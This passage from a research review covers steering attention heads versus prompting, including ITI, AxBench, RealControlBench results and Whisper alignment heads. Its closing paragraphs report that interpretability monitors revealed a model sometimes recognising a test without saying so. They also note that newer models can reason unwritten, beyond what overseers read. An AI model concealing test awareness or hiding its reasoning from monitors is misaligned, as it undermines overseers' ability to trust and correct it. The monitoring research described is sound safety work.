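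Later methods mainly try to make highlighting more efficient. PASTA edits the attention weights, so it doesn't work with FlashAttention, a widely used program that speeds up attention by never storing all the weights. SPA, which Tian and Zhang published in 2025, adjusts the final logits instead but has to run the model several times. SEKA, from *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), changes the keys of the marked tokens before the model calculates attention, which adds almost no computation. Selecting its heads takes one or two minutes, compared with about two hours for PASTA. *PRISM-Δ* (2026) has the closest link to research on copying. It cites induction heads and retrieval heads, among other evidence that heads specialise, as a reason to give each head its own weight.

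The simplest alternative is to mark the text with words or symbols. *It Is Not About What You Say* uses asterisks, quotation marks, and tags that read "mark" or "emphasize". These add a few tokens and require neither a search for heads nor access to the model's internals. Attention steering allows finer adjustment, since α can take any value. Because steering increases attention to the marked words by design, that increase is not evidence of success. A highlighting method has to improve the answers by more than the marks do, and by enough to justify the extra work.

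### Asking for more copying

People can also change how much a model copies just by asking. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, started from the observation that, among six models, those that copied more from their sources made fewer unsupported statements. They measure copying in two ways:

coverage = Σ |f| / |A| and density = Σ |f|² / |A|

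Here |A| is the length of the answer and |f| is the length of each copied fragment. A 20-token answer with copied fragments of 8 and 6 tokens has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of 5. Splitting the same 14 tokens into one-token fragments would leave the coverage unchanged but reduce the density to 0.7.

They wrote three prompts. The "order" prompt makes the model select relevant sentences from the source and arrange them into an answer. The "link" prompt also allows short transitions between the sentences. The "refine" prompt makes the model write an answer, then repeatedly criticise and revise it until it copies enough from the source. The table shows how well the source supports the answers, averaged over two automatic checkers and three datasets, with two ordinary prompts for comparison.

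| Model | Ask for attribution | Ask for citations | Order | Link | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77.6 | 60.5 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 77.4 | 91.4 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.5 | 81.6 | 91.7 | 86.8 | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9 | 74.6 | 91.0 | 80.5 | 88.9 |

All three prompts scored higher than both ordinary ones on every model. But a sentence copied from a source is almost certain to count as supported by it, so these scores don't show that the answers were correct or helpful. A judge model that compared the answers for distortions and false causal claims rated the link prompt below both ordinary ones on Llama and DeepSeek. The refine prompt did well with the judge and produced the most fluent text of the three, but it required several rounds of writing.

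Long and colleagues then used the answers for preference training (DPO), as in RetMask, but created the contrast between good and bad answers by changing the prompt instead of masking heads. With only 365 questions, they raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on FaithEval, where documents contradict common knowledge, to 92.8 per cent. The best alternative, trained on 18,000 examples, reached 80.2. The lead is partly due to the training data, because 241 of the questions came from FaithEval, though not from the part used for testing. On ConFiQA, a fairer test, their model was 5 to 9 points ahead of the best method that had not trained on that dataset. Their approach does not require identifying any heads, and a method that uses heads to keep a model faithful to its sources should have to outperform it.

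A simpler method is to repeat the input. When a question follows a document, the model processes the document's tokens without access to the question. If the prompt contains everything twice, each token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. Nearly every token in the second copy also has an earlier match for token induction heads to use. Any benefit could come from either effect, and the first doesn't depend on induction heads. Repetition also doubles the length of the prompt and the size of its key-value cache.

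None of these studies derives a prompting rule from concept heads or token induction heads and then tests it. One possible rule is to write a name the same way every time. This might help because token induction heads need an exact match, and "NASA" and "Nasa" can split into different tokens. Technical writers already give this advice for other reasons. To test whether the heads explain any benefit, researchers could compare consistent with varied spelling, then repeat the comparison with the token induction heads disabled and again with random heads disabled. If the rule works through token induction, disabling the token induction heads should remove most of its benefit, and disabling random heads should not.

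## Comparisons with simpler methods, and use in released systems

*AxBench* and *RealControlBench* compare steering with prompting, but neither tests a method built on copying heads. *RealControlBench* does include inference-time intervention (ITI), which steers selected attention heads but chooses them differently.

### Choosing heads with a probe

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted to make models more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. ITI works like this:

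1. Give the model each question together with a true or a false answer, and save every head's output x at the last token.
2. For each head, train a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that the answer is true as σ(θ · x), where θ is a learned vector. Rank the heads by their probes' accuracy on held-out examples and keep the top 48.
3. For each of these heads, subtract its average output on false answers from its average output on true ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v.
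4. While the model writes, add α · s · v to the head's output at every token. Here s is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along v, and α sets the strength.

In LLaMA-7B, the best head's probe was right 83.3 per cent of the time, while the probes of many other heads did no better than chance. The table compares ITI with other ways of using 5 per cent of the questions. The first column multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that always answers "I have no comment" is perfectly truthful but uninformative.

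| Method | Truthful × informative (%) | Truthful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 |
| ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Examples in the prompt, with ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 |

Putting examples in the prompt worked better than ITI alone, and combining the two worked slightly better still. ITI raised the loss on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.48 nats, which makes the right token about 27 per cent less probable. But the shift learned from TruthfulQA also slightly improved accuracy on three other sets of questions.

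Selecting heads seems to have helped. In a separate comparison, shifting only the selected heads scored 42.3 on the combined measure, while shifting all heads scored 35.4. Li and colleagues' main comparisons include random directions, which scored 31.2, but not a test of 48 randomly chosen heads. These results therefore support changing few heads, but don't show that the probes found the right ones.

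### Good detectors can be poor controls

A probe can find information in a head's output that the model never uses. *AxBench*, the earlier of the two benchmarks, shows how much detection and steering results can differ. Wu and colleagues tested most methods on both tasks, using the residual stream rather than single heads. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two models. The first column shows the AUC for detection, where 0.5 is chance, and the second the benchmark's combined score for steering, from 0 to 2.

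| Method | Detecting a concept | Steering towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both purposes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Linear probes were among the best detectors but the second-worst steering method. ITI has the same problem to a lesser degree. Shifting heads along the probe's own vector θ scored 34.8, while shifting them along the difference between averages scored 42.3, so step 3 does not use θ.

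Prompting's average score also rose from 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter version, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a steering method that matches prompting on a small model may not do so on a larger one.

### RealControlBench

Cai and colleagues published *RealControlBench* in October 2026. It covers five domains:

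- following an instruction about the form of an answer;
- deciding whether to use a tool, and then using it;
- solving mathematics problems;
- shortening the reasoning without losing the right answer;
- judging whether an action by a command-line agent is safe.

They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it with prompting, ITI and four methods that steer the residual stream, plus a sparse autoencoder on Gemma. The table gives success rates in per cent for the three models in that order. For each model and test, the fourth column gives the best result of any steering method other than ITI.

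| Test | Unmodified | Prompting | Best other steering | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 3.2 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 95.6 / 90.9 / 89.9 | 39.3 / 28.0 / 34.0 | 3.2 / 1.4 / 0.5 |
| Tool use, including the follow-up | 13.0 / 2.0 / 20.5 | 24.5 / 20.8 / 45.3 | 18.3 / 4.0 / 26.5 | 14.3 / 2.3 / 21.3 |
| Tool use over a whole conversation | 8.3 / 3.0 / 0.5 | 9.5 / 4.7 / 1.0 | 10.5 / 7.0 / 1.2 | 8.2 / 3.3 / 0.7 |
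| Mathematics (MATH500) | 81.4 / 48.6 / 50.4 | 79.3 / 52.1 / 47.9 | 84.3 / 51.8 / 51.1 | 83.2 / 47.5 / 50.7 |
| Judging safety | 37.2 / 34.7 / 33.8 | 46.9 / 51.1 / 48.9 | 48.3 / 46.1 / 51.1 | 37.2 / 33.0 / 29.3 |

Prompting beat every steering method on the first two tests in all three models, and its lead was by far the largest in following instructions. In the follow-up test, a user might ask the model to adjust the sound level without giving a volume. The model has to ask for the volume, then call the tool correctly once it has the answer.

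For the instruction-following test, Cai and colleagues chose each steering method's settings on the same 200 questions they used for scoring. That favours steering, so if anything the results understate prompting's advantage. Steering worked fairly well for simple changes of form. The residual-stream methods other than the autoencoder got the models to write entirely in lowercase at least 79 per cent of the time. But no steering method ever got a model to end its answer with "Hope this helps!", while prompting succeeded more than 91 per cent of the time. Much of this difference is probably because an instruction gives the model the sentence to copy, whereas a fixed vector contains no text.

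Cai and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that fits this explanation. Suppose a prompt and a steering vector can each move one activation by at most a distance B, and only in directions that don't harm the model's usefulness. Let g be the gradient of the desired behaviour along those directions. For small changes, neither can improve the behaviour by more than B‖g‖, and the best vector reaches this limit. But a prompt also changes the keys and values that later layers read from earlier tokens. A vector added at one place can't do this, so the limit doesn't apply to the full effect of a prompt.

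Steering did better in some of the other tests, but usually only slightly. Over whole conversations, the best steering methods succeeded in 63 of 600 cases on Qwen, against 57 for prompting, and in 42 against 28 on Llama. Steering also led in judging safety on Qwen and Gemma, but that lead is of limited use because every method in the table was right far less often than a classifier that called every action safe would have been. Such a classifier would have been right 65 per cent of the time on Qwen's test set and 86 per cent on Gemma's, though it would have missed every unsafe action.

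### Why the probe scores could not rank the heads

ITI followed instructions hardly better than the unmodified model, which may be partly because of how its heads were chosen. Cai and colleagues trained the probes on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase". They then tested the probe for each of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads on 40 examples. For each of the five instructions, the median accuracy was 100 per cent, and between 643 and 745 probes made no mistakes.

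More than 600 heads tied for first place, so which 48 ITI used depended on how the software broke the tie. This problem did not arise on TruthfulQA, where the best head reached only 83.3 per cent. More examples would separate some of the tied heads, but might not help much, because the probe's task is too easy. It only has to detect that the prompt contains an extra instruction, and many heads may carry that information without helping the model to follow the instruction.

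Cai and colleagues suggest ranking heads by the effect of changing them, measured on held-out examples. They have not yet tested this explanation, and they show the ties only for Qwen3-8B on this one task. ITI did help on Gemma, where it raised the share of correct first decisions about tools from 38.7 to 44.8 per cent, about as much as the best residual-stream method other than the autoencoder.

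This failure is weak evidence about copying heads, which researchers often choose by activation patching or ablation. Both methods measure a head's effect on the output, as Cai and colleagues recommend. Other methods choose heads that attend to the text the model is reproducing, which is a more specific sign than a probe's success.

*RealControlBench* also has no task in which the model must search a long document or choose between its context and its memory. Copying heads matter most in these tasks, and RetMask and LongGuard worked better on them with chosen heads than with random ones. It remains open whether methods that target specific heads would beat prompting on equally realistic tasks of this kind. One could test this by adding questions about retrieved documents to the benchmark and comparing JuICE, for example, with a carefully written instruction. On the existing tasks, a function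 vector for "answer in lowercase" would be a natural method to add to the comparison.

### Steering towards correct reasoning

Better head selection won't help if no fixed shift can produce the desired behaviour. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that would make a model reason correctly. They built ChainSearch, an arithmetic game in which the model combines some of six numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425, the model could start with 6 × 75 = 450, but it can't reach the target from there and has to go back. Starting with 10 × 50 = 500 works, because 500 − 75 = 425.

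A model with only 3 million parameters, trained on written-out searches that included the dead ends, solved 71 per cent of new problems. By the end of a search, linear probes predicted with an AUC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be right.

Steering along such directions did not help consistently. The best result among the attention-head experiments was five answers corrected and three spoiled out of 256, and the next best was five corrected and four spoiled. Shifting 22 heads along the probes' directions corrected three answers and spoiled seven. Nwadike and colleagues also compared random heads with heads whose outputs differed most between correct and incorrect searches, using 512 problems per setting. Neither choice brought a consistent gain. Even vectors they trained directly to make correct answers more probable did not reliably improve what the model wrote.

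The tests could have missed a gain of about one percentage point, and a tiny model trained on one game may not resemble a large one. In *RealControlBench*, the best steering method improved accuracy on MATH500 in each model, but only by two to nine problems out of 280.

There is also reason to expect less from steering in ChainSearch than in knowledge conflicts. In a knowledge conflict, the model already has both answers available, and an intervention only has to change which one it uses. In ChainSearch the right move is different for every problem, so a fixed vector can't supply it and would instead have to make the model search better in general.

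### From released code to deployment

Researchers can release code or weights without anyone using them in a product. Li and colleagues are an example. ITI adds the same vector at every token, so they could store the sum of the shifts in each layer's bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output:

bias = α Σ Q · s · v, summed over the selected heads in the layer

Here Q is a head's output matrix. A published version of Llama 2 has these biases built in. Anyone can run it as an ordinary model, but its publication doesn't show that any company relies on it.

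Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, is the clearest case of software that depends on a list of identified heads. One part of the model processes the recording, and another writes the transcript using cross-attention heads, which take their queries from the text and their keys and values from the audio. According to *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner* (2025), some of these heads capture which stretch of audio belongs to which word, although developers don't usually train such models to produce word timings.

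OpenAI's code change *word-level timestamps in `transcribe()`* uses selected attention heads in Whisper, called "alignment heads", to find when each word is spoken. The software smooths these heads' attention patterns, then uses dynamic time warping, an algorithm that matches two sequences without changing the order of either, to find the path through the audio that best fits the words. That path gives the start and end of each word. The smallest multilingual version of Whisper uses six alignment heads, five of them in the last layer.

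Hollemans (2023), in *add word-level timestamps to Whisper*, extended the feature beyond OpenAI's own code to Transformers, a widely used library from the company Hugging Face. According to *Alignment heads for Whisper word-level timestamps with Hugging Face Transformers* (hollance), the library can predict word timings only if a model's settings include a list of layer and head numbers. A version history on the website of Protect AI, a security company, records an update that added such a list to a released model.

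This is stronger evidence of practical use than a research repository, because the heads are part of a general-purpose tool. But OpenAI's code change labels the feature experimental, and Mintlify's *Word timestamps* describes it as an option that users have to switch on. These sources don't show how many transcription services depend on it. Alignment heads are also similar to copying heads but not the same. Like a retrieval head, an alignment head attends to the source of what the model is writing, but the source is audio, and the software reads the attention pattern without changing what the model does.

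Saving memory would be another natural use, since a provider could adopt it without users changing anything. DuoAttention keeps the full cache only for the heads that need distant text, and the paper reports measurements of speed, memory and accuracy. These measurements show what a provider could save, but they don't show that any provider has adopted the method. Better evidence of adoption would be a serving library that lists retrieval heads for particular models, or a provider's own account of using such a list.

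A different kind of interpretability does have a documented use in deployed systems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes monitors that Anthropic runs in production, based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. According to the update, dated 3 December 2026, the team now puts less effort into fully explaining neural networks and more into safety work that should pay off within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its written reasoning could miss more.

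*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains one way to translate activations into words. One language model describes an activation, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training the two together favours descriptions that preserve what the activation contains. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts this with tools such as sparse autoencoders, whose outputs people still have to interpret. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that, during a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it.

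These tools work on whole activations and don't require anyone to know what a particular head does. They are good evidence that interpretability can help to run a real service, but not that research on copying heads has done so. Like Whisper's word timings, they read information from a model without changing its behaviour. Interpretability methods also did best against prompting on this kind of task in *AxBench*, where several detected concepts slightly better than prompting did. A monitor can still misclassify an activation, and Anthropic's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.
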